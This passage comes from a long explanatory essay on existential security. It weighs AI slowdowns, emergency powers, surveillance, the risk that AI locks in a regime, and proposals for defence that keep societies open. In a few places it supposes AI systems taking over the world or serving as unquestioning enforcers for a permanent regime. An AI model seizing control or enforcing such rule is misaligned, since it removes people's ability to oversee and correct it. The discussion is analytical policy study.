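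Carlsmith argues that whether rival countries race to build superintelligence depends on what each expects the other to do. Suppose the chance of extinction is 50% if one country rushes, 60% if its rival does, and 10% if both go slowly. If the first country expects the rival to rush, it has reason to rush too. If it expects the rival to go slowly, rushing would add 40 percentage points to the risk of extinction, which could easily outweigh the benefits of winning. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag together but will each chase a hare if they expect the others to leave. This reasoning fails if either government thinks the danger is imaginary.

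Even willing countries would find restraint hard to maintain. Carlsmith cites an estimate that better algorithms halve the computing power needed for a given performance every eight months. At that rate, a secret project with a tenth of a paused leader's computing power could catch up in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth in about four and a half. Algorithmic progress might slow during a pause because researchers would have fewer chips for experiments, but AI could also speed it up. Countries would also need a way to approve new systems as safe, and inspectors from a rival country might pass on what they learned. Carlsmith still thinks a large coalition could probably hold back the most dangerous systems for at least a few years.

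He worries most that restraint could concentrate power. If countries merged their AI projects, or one country enforced the rules with overwhelming military strength, whoever was in charge could abuse that position. Finding every secret algorithm project might also take surveillance he calls "extremely scary". Democracies could lose their lead to authoritarian states, and other dangers, such as engineered pandemics, might grow while the world waited. He still thinks restraint is worth serious effort, but he doesn't think safety researchers should give up everything else to campaign for it.

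### The plan for 2040

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, published a plan to delay superintelligence until 2040. According to Axios' *First look*, the plan calls for a verified slowdown by the United States and China as part of an agreement among all the major powers. Several companies in several countries would keep developing AI, but slowly. They would have to show outsiders "everything but the model weights" (the numbers that make up a trained AI system). Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the plan's six authors, said the group wanted to recommend what would be good even if its audience probably wouldn't listen.

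Spreading development among several companies and countries partly addresses Carlsmith's fear of concentrated power. But the openness that lets outsiders check a company's work would also show rivals how to build the same systems. The slowdown would probably also have to last much longer than the few years Carlsmith thinks countries could maintain it with reasonable confidence.

If superintelligence could prevent every death as soon as it arrived, delaying it by ten years would result in about 620 million deaths, at 170,000 a day. To save that many people now alive, the delay would have to lower the risk of extinction by about eight percentage points. For someone concerned only with humanity's survival, a reduction of about one point would be enough at Carlsmith's background rate of 0.1% a year. Both figures assume that the slowdown creates no new dangers.

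### What can be measured

The best speed depends on several quantities, and the evidence for them varies greatly:

| Quantity | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Deaths during a delay | Governments count them, though nobody knows how many superintelligence could prevent |
| Value of extra consumption | Standard estimates imply that doubling consumption cuts the value of an extra dollar by between a half and three-quarters, but nobody has seen people become 55 times richer in 40 years |
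| Speed of algorithmic progress | Researchers estimate that the computing power needed halves every 5 to 14 months |
| Existential risk from sources other than AI | The long record of natural disasters puts natural risk below 1 in 870,000 a year, but the man-made part is a matter of opinion |
| Risk of launching superintelligence today | Expert opinion, which varies enormously |
| How much a year of safety work lowers that risk | No accepted measure |

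How much weight future people deserve is a moral question that measurement cannot settle. The answer can matter as much as any number in the table, as the difference between waits of 9 and 38 years shows.

The most important unknown for AI is how much a year of safety work reduces risk, because that determines whether a delay is worthwhile. Governments could learn something about this by testing advanced systems repeatedly as researchers improve them. In Bostrom's model, a system's chance of failing each test equals its true risk. A system with a 20% chance of killing everyone would therefore pass a test 80% of the time, and one with a 10% chance would pass 90% of the time. A few such tests could expose an extremely dangerous system but could not reliably distinguish a 20% risk from a 10% one.

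## Whether emergency measures can be undone

A government that wrongly decided to slow AI down could limit the damage by lifting its restrictions. But Bostrom warned that a temporary ban on superintelligence might become permanent, and critics of the security-first view fear that surveillance and emergency rule might too. Governments have given up some emergency powers within months and kept others for decades.

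### How an issue becomes a matter of survival

In the 1990s Ole Wæver, Barry Buzan and other scholars in Copenhagen studied how leaders get people to accept measures they would normally reject, a process they called securitization. *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), by Buzan, Wæver and Jaap de Wilde, describes its steps. A speaker with some authority declares that a threat could destroy something the listeners value, such as their country. The speaker then asks for measures outside ordinary politics, such as secret courts or detention without trial. The book calls this attempt a "securitizing move", and the issue is securitized only if the audience agrees.

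The American response to the attacks of September 2001 fits this pattern. President George W. Bush said that terrorists threatened the country's way of life, and within seven weeks Congress had passed the Patriot Act, which expanded the government's surveillance powers. Only one senator voted against it. However, a president who wants a secret programme may have to persuade an audience of only a few officials and judges rather than the public.

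Calling something a security threat often changes little. *Climate Change and Global Security* (2022) notes that critics associate securitization with secrecy, state violence and the suspension of rights. It adds that many government agencies already treat climate change as a security issue, yet few governments have suspended rights because of it. Trump's dismissal of AI takeover as a hoax shows even more clearly that a powerful audience can refuse to be persuaded.

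Buzan and Wæver generally thought it better to return an issue to ordinary politics, a process they called desecuritization. This is easiest when the threat has an end, as a war does.

### Humanity as the thing to protect

The political scientist Nathan Sears applied the theory to humanity in a 2020 article, *Existential security*. National security protects states, and human security, which the United Nations promoted in the 1990s, protects individuals from dangers such as hunger and violence. Sears thought neither suited man-made dangers that could end civilization, and that treating these dangers as matters of national security could make them worse. He proposed a form of security that protects humankind, and looked for the exceptional measures this would require. He assumed that the logic of security stays the same whatever is being protected.

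Tom Hobson and Olaf Corry (2023) doubt that emergency measures can be undone, in a reply also titled *Existential security*. They distinguish threats, which are direct and looming, from risks, which are conditions that might lead to harm later. An enemy army can surrender, but the possibility that someone will misuse biology never goes away. Emergency measures against risks could therefore spread to more and more of life, with no event to mark when they should end.

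Hobson and Corry also object that nobody can speak for humanity from outside politics. People have often defined "humanity" or "civilization" in ways that left others out, and some countries create far more of the danger than others. They fear that in practice a "global security elite" would pursue existential security in the interests of powerful states.

The first objection is stronger against exceptional powers than against permanent safeguards. Cities always face the risk of fire, but they manage it with permanent fire brigades, not emergency rule. The second objection applies to nearly every international institution, and powerful states also gain when nobody restrains them. But the objection still gives weaker countries a good reason to ask who could declare and end an emergency on humanity's behalf.

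### Does government shrink back after a crisis?

In *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987), the economic historian Robert Higgs gave the best-known account of why emergency powers last. A war or depression makes people demand action, and the government expands. When the crisis ends, the government shrinks, but not to the size it would have been without the crisis. Higgs called this the ratchet effect. New agencies have staff and clients who want to keep them, and people get used to measures they once thought intolerable.

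*Extensions and Expansions of the Ratchet Effect* (Hall and Yonk, 2025) introduces a set of essays by writers sympathetic to the theory. One essay extends it to rivalry between the United States and China. In this account, each country's expansion of power is a crisis for the other, so neither has much chance to scale back. This resembles the security dilemma, and it would make emergency powers adopted during an AI race less likely to be temporary.

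Some of the evidence for a ratchet is weaker than it looks. Hall and Yonk report that the US federal government employed 1.9 million people in January 1950 and 3 million in June 2024. But the population more than doubled over that period, so federal employment per person fell by about 30%. State and local governments grew much faster, but they mostly employ people such as teachers, and that growth is hard to blame on wars.

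The economist Tyler Cowen made a similar criticism of Higgs's account, which Caplan quoted on Econlib (2014). Sweden stayed out of both world wars and had a fairly mild depression, yet it has one of the largest governments in the developed world relative to its economy.

Young and Bologna (2016), in *Crises and Government*, tested the theory on 70 countries between 1966 and 2010. Crises mostly had no statistically significant effect on the size or scope of government, and inflation and currency crises were followed by less regulation. However, countries that spent more years in crisis had weaker legal systems and property rights by the end of the period, though the weak legal systems may have helped cause the crises. These were also economic crises, which give governments less reason to expand the police than wars or terrorism do.

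A government's size is a poor measure of its coercive power. The United States has cut its nuclear stockpile by almost 90% since the 1960s, but the president can still order a nuclear attack without anyone else's consent.

### What happens after a state of emergency

According to *The Architecture of Emergency Constitutions*, about 90% of the world's constitutions have provisions for dealing with a state of emergency, and at least 137 countries declared one between 1985 and 2014.

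*Returning to the Status Quo Ante?* (Bjørnskov and Voigt, 2024) examined how quickly civil liberties recovered after 850 emergencies. A fair share of countries returned to their earlier level very rapidly, but some took a long time, and some may never have returned in practice. Recovery was slower where the constitution gave the executive more power during an emergency. *Emergencies* (Bjørnskov and Voigt, 2022) found that basic rights suffered more where an emergency was easier to declare.

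*When Democracy has a Fever* (Lührmann and Rooney, 2019) studied 60 democracies from 1974 to 2016 and found that a democracy was 59% more likely to decline under a state of emergency. The later version, *Autocratization by Decree*, put the figure at 75%. If the usual chance of decline were 4% a year, for example, that increase would raise it to 7%, so most democracies would still get through the year without declining. The emergency does not necessarily cause the decline. Lührmann and Rooney compare it to a fever, which may be a symptom of an illness and also make it worse.

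The pandemic tested emergency powers almost everywhere at once. International IDEA counted some form of legal exception in 59% of 166 countries in *Taking Stock After Two Years of Covid-19* (2022). In *Covid and the Constitution*, Bjørnskov and Voigt (2026) found that unlawful emergencies were substantially more likely in democracies, and that the risk was higher where the rule of law was stronger. One possible reason is that rulers who face few legal limits can do more without breaking the law.

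In March 2020, Hungary's parliament let Prime Minister Viktor Orbán rule by decree with no end date, as V-Dem's *Pandemic Backsliding* describes. Parliament revoked that law in June, but the government declared a new emergency in the autumn. In 2022, when the danger from the pandemic had largely passed, Orbán declared another emergency because of the war in Ukraine, and parliament repeatedly extended it.

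Governments can also use an emergency to make changes that outlast it. The Israel Democracy Institute describes how India combined emergency measures with a constitutional change to end the autonomy of Jammu and Kashmir in 2018 and 2019. To prevent this, CIDOB (2024), a Barcelona research centre, recommends that countries make no permanent changes until ordinary democratic politics resumes.

### American surveillance since 2001

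Congress put expiry dates on 16 of the Patriot Act's surveillance provisions, and in 2006 it made 14 of them permanent. One of the other two, Section 215, let investigators demand business records. The National Security Agency secretly relied on it to collect records of most Americans' phone calls. The public learned of this from Edward Snowden in 2013.

The Congressional Research Service's *Origins and Impact of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) Provisions* reports that Section 215 lapsed for one day in 2015, and that Congress then renewed it with new limits that ended the bulk collection. It expired again on 15 March 2020. The Department of Justice told two senators that the law had then returned to its wording of 25 October 2001, with some exceptions. Investigators could still use the expired powers in investigations that had already begun.

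The digital-rights group EFF reports that the House voted to extend Section 215 for three years, but the power expired when lawmakers could not agree on wider reforms. An expiry date can therefore end a power that most legislators would like to keep.

Another provision, Section 702, allows the government to collect the messages of foreigners abroad from American companies. Congress passed it in 2008, after a secret programme that Bush had started in 2001 became public. In June, McDaniel (2026) reported in *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday* that Congress was about to let it lapse. Collection would continue anyway, because a court authorizes it for a year at a time and that authorization remains valid after the law lapses. According to the government, Section 702 supplies material for over 60% of the president's daily intelligence briefing, so any president would find it hard to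 give up.

### Why some powers lapsed

Mises Wire, a libertarian site, lists rationing and the withholding of income tax from wages among American measures from the Second World War. Rationing was over by 1947, but employers still withhold tax.

British identity cards lasted longer than the war that justified them. The government introduced them in 1939 for conscription, security and rationing, and 39 government agencies were using the records by 1950. That December, a driver named Clarence Willcock refused to show his card to a policeman. He lost in court, but the Lord Chief Justice criticized the police for routinely demanding cards, and the government abolished the cards in 1952.

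| Measure | Who noticed the burden | Sign that the danger had passed | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| American wartime rationing | Nearly every household | The war ended | Petrol rationing ended in 1945 and sugar rationing in 1947 |
| British identity cards | Everyone, but only occasionally | The war ended | The government abolished them seven years later |
| Pandemic lockdowns | Nearly everyone | Vaccines arrived and death rates fell | Nearly all governments had lifted them by early 2023 |
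| Collection of American phone records | Almost nobody until 2013 | None that everyone accepted | It ended in 2015, after a leak |
| Section 702 | Mainly foreigners, who cannot vote in the United States | None that everyone accepted | Still in use in June 2026 |

These few cases suggest that governments give up a power more readily when most voters feel its burden every day, when the danger has clearly passed, and when few officials gain from keeping it. China's strict pandemic controls were also hugely expensive, and the government dropped most of them in December 2022, shortly after protests in several cities. Earlier that year, officials in Zhengzhou had used phone-based pandemic health codes to stop more than 1,300 bank depositors from travelling or protesting.

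A worldwide system for preventing catastrophe would probably resemble Section 702 more than rationing. Automated surveillance could run without bothering most people, its managers would value the information, and no event would show that the danger was over. A cap on AI training would be different, because AI companies would bear the cost immediately and have the money to lobby against it.

A government can also lift a restriction while keeping the power to reimpose it. California let businesses reopen in June 2021, but a lawyer for one of them told RealClearInvestigations (2022) that the governor could close them again for as long as the state of emergency lasted. The emergency did not end until February 2023. Bostrom's standby surveillance system would make this kind of reserve power permanent, since the government could switch the system on at any time.

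### Could AI make a regime permanent?

Every emergency regime so far has depended on people who grow old, change their minds and sometimes refuse orders. In *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that AI able to do everything people can do would remove these limits. They think an institution built on such AI could pursue the same goals for millions of years, and perhaps trillions.

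The first step is to preserve the goals. A founder's intentions become harder to establish after the founder dies, but an institution could store complete copies of the AI systems that had learned those intentions. If a later system drifted from its goals, the institution could compare it with a stored copy and reset it.

Digital copies can make this extremely reliable. Suppose a file has a one-in-a-thousand chance of becoming corrupted each year. A single copy would have a 63% chance of corruption within a thousand years. If the institution kept five copies and each year restored any damaged ones to match the majority, at least three would have to fail in the same year to corrupt the record. The chance of that is about 1% over a million years, assuming the copies fail independently. Keeping more copies would not protect against a flaw that they all share.

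The second step is loyal enforcement. AI police and soldiers with the institution's goals would fire on a crowd if ordered to, whereas the East German security forces at Leipzig refused. The third step is avoiding a succession crisis, which is possible because an AI ruler need never die. Caplan expected contact with free rival states to demoralize a regime's future leaders, but this institution would not need to train any. If it also had overwhelming military power, no outsider could remove it.

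Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that such an institution is feasible, but do not claim that anyone will build it. It would require a reliable way to give AI chosen goals, and enough power to defeat any opponent. In Cold Takes' *Weak point in “most important century”*, Holden Karnofsky lists lock-in among the weakest points of his argument that this could be the most important century in history. He calls his main discussion of lock-in "pretty hand-wavy".

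AI could make emergency powers much harder to undo without making them permanent. If AI cut a regime's annual chance of falling from 2% to 0.2%, the regime would last 500 years on average instead of 50.

### Hanson's case for decay

The economist Robin Hanson doubts that a lasting institution would keep its values. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, on the blog Overcoming Bias, he points out that cities, firms and nations can outlive their members indefinitely, but their values often change greatly. Software can also last forever, but programmers keep altering it to suit new conditions until its parts are so entangled that they have to replace it.

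Hanson's *Will World Government Rot?* (Overcoming Bias) extends the argument to law, firms and empires. Legal systems grow more complicated and harder to change, older firms grow more slowly, and empires rise and fall. Competitors usually replace what has decayed, but a world government would have none. Hanson suspects that it would decay in the same way, and the whole world with it, though he asks whether a very simple system with few connected parts might avoid this.

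His examples are suggestive, but rivals conquered many of the old empires, and a world government would have no rivals. Finnveden and his co-authors could also reply that an AI institution would change its methods while checking that its goals stayed the same. The main dispute is whether it could do both for thousands of years. History provides little evidence on this, because no past institution could make exact copies of its founders' minds.

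Hanson later qualified his view in *Beware Competent World Govt*, on Overcoming Bias. He writes that a world government using any existing form of government probably wouldn't last long, but one run by futarchy might. Under futarchy, a system he invented, voters choose measurable goals, and betting markets are used to choose the policies most likely to achieve them. A world government run this way might be very good at preventing rivals if its goal were its own survival.

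The regime's eventual decay would be little comfort to people who lived under it during its first three centuries. It would also be a serious problem for the security-first view, because a decaying institution cannot keep existential risk low for a million years. Defenders of a permanent safeguard therefore need to show that the institution would last, but a stronger case that it would last also gives critics more reason to fear it.

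MacAskill accepts part of this problem, which he calls the lock-in paradox. He thinks humanity may need to lock in some institutions to prevent a worse and more complete lock-in of values. Hanson replies that any central power strong enough to do this might cause the lock-in it was meant to prevent.

### Telling whether a power is reversible

An emergency power is reversible in the sense that matters here only if people can end it when they choose, so eventual collapse does not count. *Permanent Emergency* observes that constitutions cover how emergencies begin far more thoroughly than how they must end. The most convincing evidence that a standing security power is reversible would be that a court or legislature had ended it against the wishes of the officials who held it, and that they had obeyed.

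To obey an order to end a surveillance system, officials would have to delete the data and dismantle the equipment. If they could restart the system in an afternoon, they would only have suspended it. Existential risk will never fall to zero, so people would also need to be able to end the emergency power while some danger remained. If an opposition party that campaigned against the system won an election and took office while it was running, that would be a good sign that the system could be undone.

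Where AI enforces emergency measures, inspectors could test whether it obeys a court's order to shut down when the head of government orders it to continue. They could also check whether human police could still do the work, since a country that could not do without the system would be afraid to switch it off.

Even a good record of governments giving up emergency powers is limited evidence about a power meant to last for centuries. If each new government had a 5% chance of refusing to give the power up when told to, the chance that every government would obey would be 60% over ten governments but only 8% over fifty.

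## Whether the goal already counts the loss of freedom

Defenders of the security-first view answer the fear that emergency rule might never end by saying that a permanent tyranny would itself be an existential catastrophe. Bostrom's definition covers the "permanent and drastic destruction" of humanity's potential, and Ord's covers a civilization "locked into a terrible form". Bostrom also counts permanent technological stagnation. Anyone who pursued existential security properly would therefore have to avoid both a permanent police state and a permanent ban on invention.

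This answer turns an objection to the goal into an objection to some ways of pursuing it. Someone who wanted to minimize existential risk would reject a world government that removed a 10% risk of extinction but brought a 13% risk of permanent tyranny, because the total risk would rise from 10% to 13%. It would be supported only if extinction were the only risk counted. On this view, Kant, Caplan and Somin give reasons to think that a world state is a bad way to make humanity safe, and Ord could agree with all of them without changing his goal.

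The answer works well against the charge that people who put existential security first must accept any regime that keeps humanity alive. Even *Beyond Existential Risk*, which rejects maxipok, says that survival is not enough. It gives the example of an AI that takes over the world and keeps some humans alive, much as people conserve giant pandas.

### Noticing a slow loss

A government agency told to prevent both extinction and permanent tyranny would probably neglect the tyranny. A new pathogen makes people ill within days, and nobody disputes that it is dangerous, but freedom can disappear through many small changes that each look reversible. If a government passes 20 security laws, and each reduces by 5% the chance that people will ever be able to remove that government, the laws together cut the chance to 36% of what it was (0.95^20), even though no single law looks disastrous.

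*Beyond Existential Risk* describes how a temporary dictatorship could become permanent. A dictator might seize power for only ten years, use them to secure another twenty, and in that time acquire AI able to enforce the regime's rule indefinitely. During the first decade, an agency looking for permanent losses would see only a temporary one.

The agency would also have to treat its own powers as a possible cause of catastrophe. *Democratising Risk*, by Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, points out that the United States responded to the danger of nuclear war by giving one person the power to launch its weapons and greatly expanding official secrecy. Cremer and Kemp doubt that the secrecy did much to stop other countries from getting the bomb. The officials responsible wanted to prevent a catastrophe, but they made the government less democratic.

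Defenders can reply that people fear dictatorship more than this objection suggests. MacAskill (2026) observes in *Supplement*, an appendix written with Philip Trammell, that there is a lot of desire to avoid authoritarian rule. Researchers also measure the health of democracies every year, so a slow decline could be noticed. But MacAskill and Trammell add that very few people work on preventing AI-assisted military coups, though this work may be among the most useful ways to counter autocracy. The objection gives governments a reason not to leave the protection of freedom to a security agency, but it does not show that the goal is wrong.

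### When survival and freedom conflict

If existential security includes everything worth protecting, it gives little guidance when one part has to give way to another. Suppose the world as it is has a 4% chance of extinction and a 1% chance of permanent tyranny, while a worldwide surveillance system would reverse those figures. The total existential risk is 5% either way, so maxipok treats the choices as equal. Most people would not, because they have views about whether tyranny is better or worse than extinction. If a free future is worth 100 and extinction is worth 0, the expected values are:

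| Value of a permanent tyranny | Without surveillance | With surveillance |
|---|---|---|
| 20 (life is still worth living) | 95.2 | 95.8 |
| 0 (no better than extinction) | 95 | 95 |
| −100 (as bad as a free future is good) | 94 | 91 |

Whether to build the surveillance system therefore depends on how bad the tyranny would be. *Beyond Existential Risk* notes that a permanent dictatorship could fall almost anywhere on the scale, since the dictator might want to do as much harm as possible, as much good as possible, or anything in between. The two probabilities are also guesses, so an official who wanted the surveillance could always estimate that the risk of tyranny is low.

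Many sensible goals have parts that conflict. A doctor who wants a patient to be healthy may have to choose between a longer life and a less painful one. But if freedom is part of existential security, putting existential security first no longer means putting safety ahead of freedom. People who agree on the goal could still disagree about every surveillance law, for the same reasons as before.

### Freedom as a common measure

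Schmidt (2023), in *The Freedom of Future People*, proposes comparing extinction and tyranny by how much freedom each would leave. He defines freedom as the options a person is actually able to choose. He argues that the reasons for valuing freedom today apply to later generations too. People change their minds, differ from one another and learn from each other's experiments, and a longer future lets more people benefit from what an experiment teaches. Germany's Constitutional Court used similar reasoning in 2021, when it ruled against a climate law for leaving too much of the cut in emissions to later years.

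Schmidt can condemn totalitarianism and extinction for the same reason, because a totalitarian regime leaves people few options and extinction leaves them none. In the Forethought example, if the world government left everyone in the future with 5% less freedom, then by his measure that loss would outweigh the benefit of removing a 1% risk of extinction.

The measure works less well for the hardest choice, between a lasting tyranny and extinction. Schmidt distinguishes a reason to promote freedom, which depends on how much of it there is and gives extra weight to people who have little, from a reason to respect it, which requires that everyone have enough. If even a little freedom adds to the total, then by the first reason a tyranny over billions of people for a million years would be better than extinction. The second reason favors extinction, because Schmidt thinks it counts against creating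 people who would have very little freedom but doesn't count in favor of creating people who would have a lot.

Schmidt also considers what he calls the Swamping Objection, that the freedom of trillions of future people would outweigh any concern for people now. He replies that present and future freedom usually go together. Free institutions tend to last, as do unfree ones, so protecting freedom now is probably the best way to secure it later. He notes that promises of a brief dictatorship on the way to a free communist society "have not turned out well so far". Catastrophes also take freedom away, as the Covid-19 pandemic did through lockdowns and early deaths. Even a risk that never comes about makes people less free. Schmidt imagines someone whose partner has decided to play Russian roulette with them in their sleep at some point in the year. The person at risk is less likely to be able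 to carry out any of their plans, and so is less free even if they survive.

These are good arguments for vaccines and safer laboratories, which protect people now as well as later. But Schmidt claims only that most measures against catastrophe preserve freedom in the near term. The measures that critics of existential security fear, such as cameras around everyone's necks, are probably exceptions.

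### Who decides what humanity's potential is?

Bostrom's definition refers to "desirable" development and Ord's to humanity's "potential". Neither mentions freedom, so a loss of freedom counts only if whoever applies the definition values freedom highly enough. A liberal would consider a regime that kept its subjects healthy, contented and obedient forever a catastrophe, but someone who cared only about happiness might consider it a triumph.

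Cremer and Kemp argue that the word "potential" hides disagreements of this kind. Bostrom puts a billion years of sustainable and equal life, without much new technology, in the same category as extinction in a nuclear war, and they doubt that many people would agree. Ord tries to be more neutral by treating humanity's potential as the whole set of possible futures, but he still counts a permanent return to foraging as a catastrophe. Cremer and Kemp reply that someone who values virtue, freedom or equality might not find a future without industry abhorrent.

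Cremer and Kemp also find Ord's plan to put security before the Long Reflection circular. People need some idea of what humanity's potential is before they can tell what threatens it, or whether they have become secure. Someone who hopes that technology will overcome the limits of human biology sees a risk in slowing it down, while others see a risk in speeding it up. A government has to choose between these views before the reflection starts. Ord writes that "we" could steer humanity to safety and then have time to think, but Cremer and Kemp ask who "we" is. They worry that a small and unrepresentative group, concentrated in a few elite universities and the San Francisco Bay Area, has been answering these questions for everyone.

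The circle is less of a problem for extinction, because people can agree to deflect an asteroid without agreeing on the best future. Cremer and Kemp accept this, and propose studying catastrophes and extinction separately from the question of which societies are good. They suggest that identifying dystopias that are bad on most moral outlooks would be an easier start than agreeing on humanity's potential. *Existential risk is badly named and leads to narrow focus on*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, similarly proposes separating extinction and collapse from stagnation and flawed futures, because the first two are bad according to more moral theories.

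Almost anyone would call a world of slaves a dystopia, so the defenders' answer holds for the worst tyrannies. It is much less reliable for milder ones. One government might consider a world without religion a permanent dystopia, while another might think the same of a world ruled by religion. If either could enforce its own view of humanity's potential, it could treat its opponents as an existential risk.

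### Losses too small to count

Ord sets aside risks that fall short of destroying humanity's potential, however important they are. This excludes a permanent but moderate loss of freedom, like the one in the Forethought example, as well as a terrible but temporary one. A police state that oppressed everyone for fifty years and then collapsed would take up 0.000005% of the next billion years. Its victims would have a strong complaint, but it would rest on their rights and suffering rather than on humanity's long-term potential.

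MacAskill developed the point about permanent losses in *Better Futures*, a 2025 series of essays. Forethought's *Introducing Better Futures* divides the expected value of the long-term future into two factors. One is the chance that humanity survives this century, meaning that it avoids extinction and anything else that would leave the future almost worthless. The other is how good the future will be if humanity survives, as a share of the best feasible future. MacAskill illustrates this with an 80% chance of survival and a future that, if humanity survives, is 10% as good as it could be. The expected value is then 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 of the best feasible future. Making survival certain would raise this to 0.1, a gain of 0.02. Leaving the chance of survival at 80% but making the future as good as possible would raise it to 0.8, a gain of 0.72, which is 36 times as large.

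The first three rows below use figures from the essay and its supplement, and the fourth shows a case that favours survival:

| Chance of survival | Share of best future achieved | Gain from certain survival | Gain from the best future | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 10% | 0.02 | 0.72 | 36 |
| 95% | 5% | 0.0025 | 0.9025 | 361 |
| 65% | 50% | 0.175 | 0.325 | 1.9 |
| 50% | 80% | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.25 |

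Survival is the larger problem only if existential risk is higher than the share of possible value that a surviving future would lose. At Ord's estimate of one in six for existential risk, a surviving future would have to achieve more than 83% of its possible value. MacAskill thinks it will fall far short of that, because a civilization could be wonderful by present standards and still make a moral mistake that wastes most of its possible value. MacAskill (2025), in *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?*, illustrates this with the medieval legend of Cockaigne, a land of plenty where nobody grows old. Medieval peasants might think that people in rich countries now live there, but those countries are far from perfect.

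The 10% is a judgement that nobody can check against a record. The model also leaves out the deaths of people now alive, which MacAskill accepts as an important separate reason to prevent a catastrophe. It compares complete solutions, although nobody knows how to bring about the best feasible future. MacAskill and Trammell guess that improving the future is 10 to 100 times more neglected than ensuring survival, and also 10 to 100 times harder to make progress on, so the two roughly cancel. Taken literally, this would leave improving the future far ahead, since they think it is a problem about 100 times larger. They conclude only that the two are at least roughly comparable as priorities, so they evidently give the guesses little weight.

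MacAskill and Trammell also suggest that the worlds people save from extinction may be worse than average. Suppose the world is equally likely to be well run, with a 2% risk of catastrophe and a future that achieves 19% of what it could, or badly run, with a 38% risk and a future that achieves 1%. If somebody prevents a catastrophe that would otherwise have happened, there is a 95% chance that the world is badly run. On average, the saved future would then achieve 1.9% of what it could, instead of the 10% average across the two kinds of world. They admit that some considerations point the other way.

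Defenders of the security-first view can answer that survival is easier to agree on. One reader of *Against Maxipok* thought that the United States, China and Russia might all promise not to end the world, but would find it much harder to agree on which values or institutions should last. Readers of MacAskill's essays disagreed about whether it is safer to aim for survival or for a better future. One argued that survival might be bad if the future contained vast numbers of suffering animals or digital minds. Another replied that attempts to improve the future can also backfire, since giving rights to digital minds might leave humans hopelessly outnumbered.

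### How large a loss is a catastrophe?

Defenders could also answer MacAskill by widening the definition. In a reply to *Against Maxipok*, Cotton-Barratt finds it plausible that most permanent changes for the worse would reduce the future to less than 10% of what it could have been, and so would count as existential catastrophes. If so, minimizing existential risk would already prevent most of the losses MacAskill describes.

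But a wide definition can count a future as an existential catastrophe even if nobody dies and nobody seizes power. If losing 90% of the possible value is a catastrophe, and humanity is likely to achieve only 10% even if it survives, then it is heading for one. Existential security would then require something close to the best possible world. Popper thought planners would suppress their critics to reach a distant ideal of this kind.

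A narrow definition avoids this but excludes many tyrannies. In their supplement, MacAskill and Trammell count a future as almost worthless only if its value is within 0.1 percentage points of zero. On that test, humanity would "survive" under a permanent dictatorship that achieved 1% of the possible value. They acknowledge that it can seem unintuitive to count some coups and AI takeovers as failures to survive, and others as only making the surviving future worse. The defenders' claim that their goal already includes freedom therefore depends on where they draw this line, which they have not agreed on.

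### The wish to control what comes after

Aiming for a better future, rather than mere survival, could give people a reason to control their descendants. If most of the possible value depends on later generations having the right values, the present generation may be tempted to choose those values for them. MacAskill sees this danger and warns against committing to any one picture of an ideal world. He argues instead for a state he calls viatopia, in which many moral views can flourish and many futures remain possible.

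In the essay series *Otherness and control in the age of AGI*, Carlsmith (2024) examines how people should treat beings whose values differ from their own. He uses the term "deep atheism" for a basic mistrust of both nature and intelligence, the belief that neither will produce anything good unless someone with good values is in charge. Yudkowsky's warnings about AI express this mistrust, since he expects a superintelligence with slightly wrong values to create a worthless future. Carlsmith argues that such mistrust can lead people to seek the same extreme control over the universe that they fear the AI will seek.

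It is hard to mistrust only machines, because if small differences in values can ruin the future, other people's values might ruin it too, including those of one's own grandchildren. Carlsmith discusses *The Abolition of Man* (1943), in which C. S. Lewis warned that a generation able to shape its descendants' minds would hold power over everyone who came later. Lewis thought humanity's growing power over nature would end as the power of a few people over all the rest.

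Every generation influences the next, and one that refused to would leave its children to be influenced by less scrupulous people. Parents who teach a child to read and argue influence her a great deal, but she can use what she learns to reject their opinions. A regime that designed its citizens never to question it would take away that ability. Carlsmith takes the danger from AI seriously, and he looks for guidance in the liberal norms that let people with different values live together.

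These norms limit how secure the future can be. If people in 2300 are free to correct the present generation's mistakes, they are also free to make worse ones, including giving up their own freedom. Only someone with lasting control over them could rule that out.

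## Proposals for security within an open society

Several writers have looked for ways to make catastrophe much less likely while leaving people free to criticize and replace their rulers. Most would rather make attacks fail than control everyone who might attempt one. They accept that some risk will remain, so none offers the permanent safety that Craig wants from a world state.

### Speeding up defence

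Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, wants to speed up technologies that make defence easier than attack without giving central authorities more power. He calls this defensive acceleration, or d/acc. In *d/acc*, Buterin (2025) argues that democracies do best when defence is easy. When attack is easier, he expects conflict until the strongest group takes over. He therefore thinks that accelerating everything, as effective accelerationism (e/acc) recommends, risks either a catastrophe or a permanent "protector". He distrusts central control because the authorities can themselves be the danger. He notes that governments funded virus research that may have started the Covid-19 pandemic, and that the World Health Organization took years to acknowledge that the disease spreads through the air.

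He illustrates the idea with an imaginary pandemic in 2042. Monitoring wastewater and social media gives early warning, and people carry pocket devices that detect the virus in the air. Any modern hospital can make a vaccine within weeks from public instructions. Most people rely on filtered air. About 60% put on a mask when their device detects the virus and stay at home if they test positive, and within two months the disease is gone.

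This could also work against a deliberate attack. Suppose each infected person would normally infect six others. If filtered air cuts that to two, and 60% of people neither catch nor spread the disease, each case leads to only 0.8 new ones. An attacker who infected 1,000 people would then cause about 5,000 cases in total, and nobody would have to identify the attacker beforehand. But the same measures would not stop a disease as infectious as measles, in which one person can infect 15 others, because each case would still lead to two more.

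Who would pay for these defences is less clear. Clean air protects everyone in a building, including people who paid nothing for it, so markets supply too little of it. The physicist Michael Nielsen points out that neither Buterin nor Bostrom has solved this problem, and his *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2023) suggests taxing technologies for the harm they do to others. *Reply to Vitalik on d/acc*, a LessWrong post, adds that the approach needs inventors to keep to its values for generations, even when other inventions pay better. Buterin proposes new ways of funding public goods. In one, jurors compare two projects at a time, and competing AI models extend their judgements to projects no juror has examined. Governments could also pay for the defences themselves, which ordinary cost-benefit analysis already supports in some cases.

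### Preparing for harm

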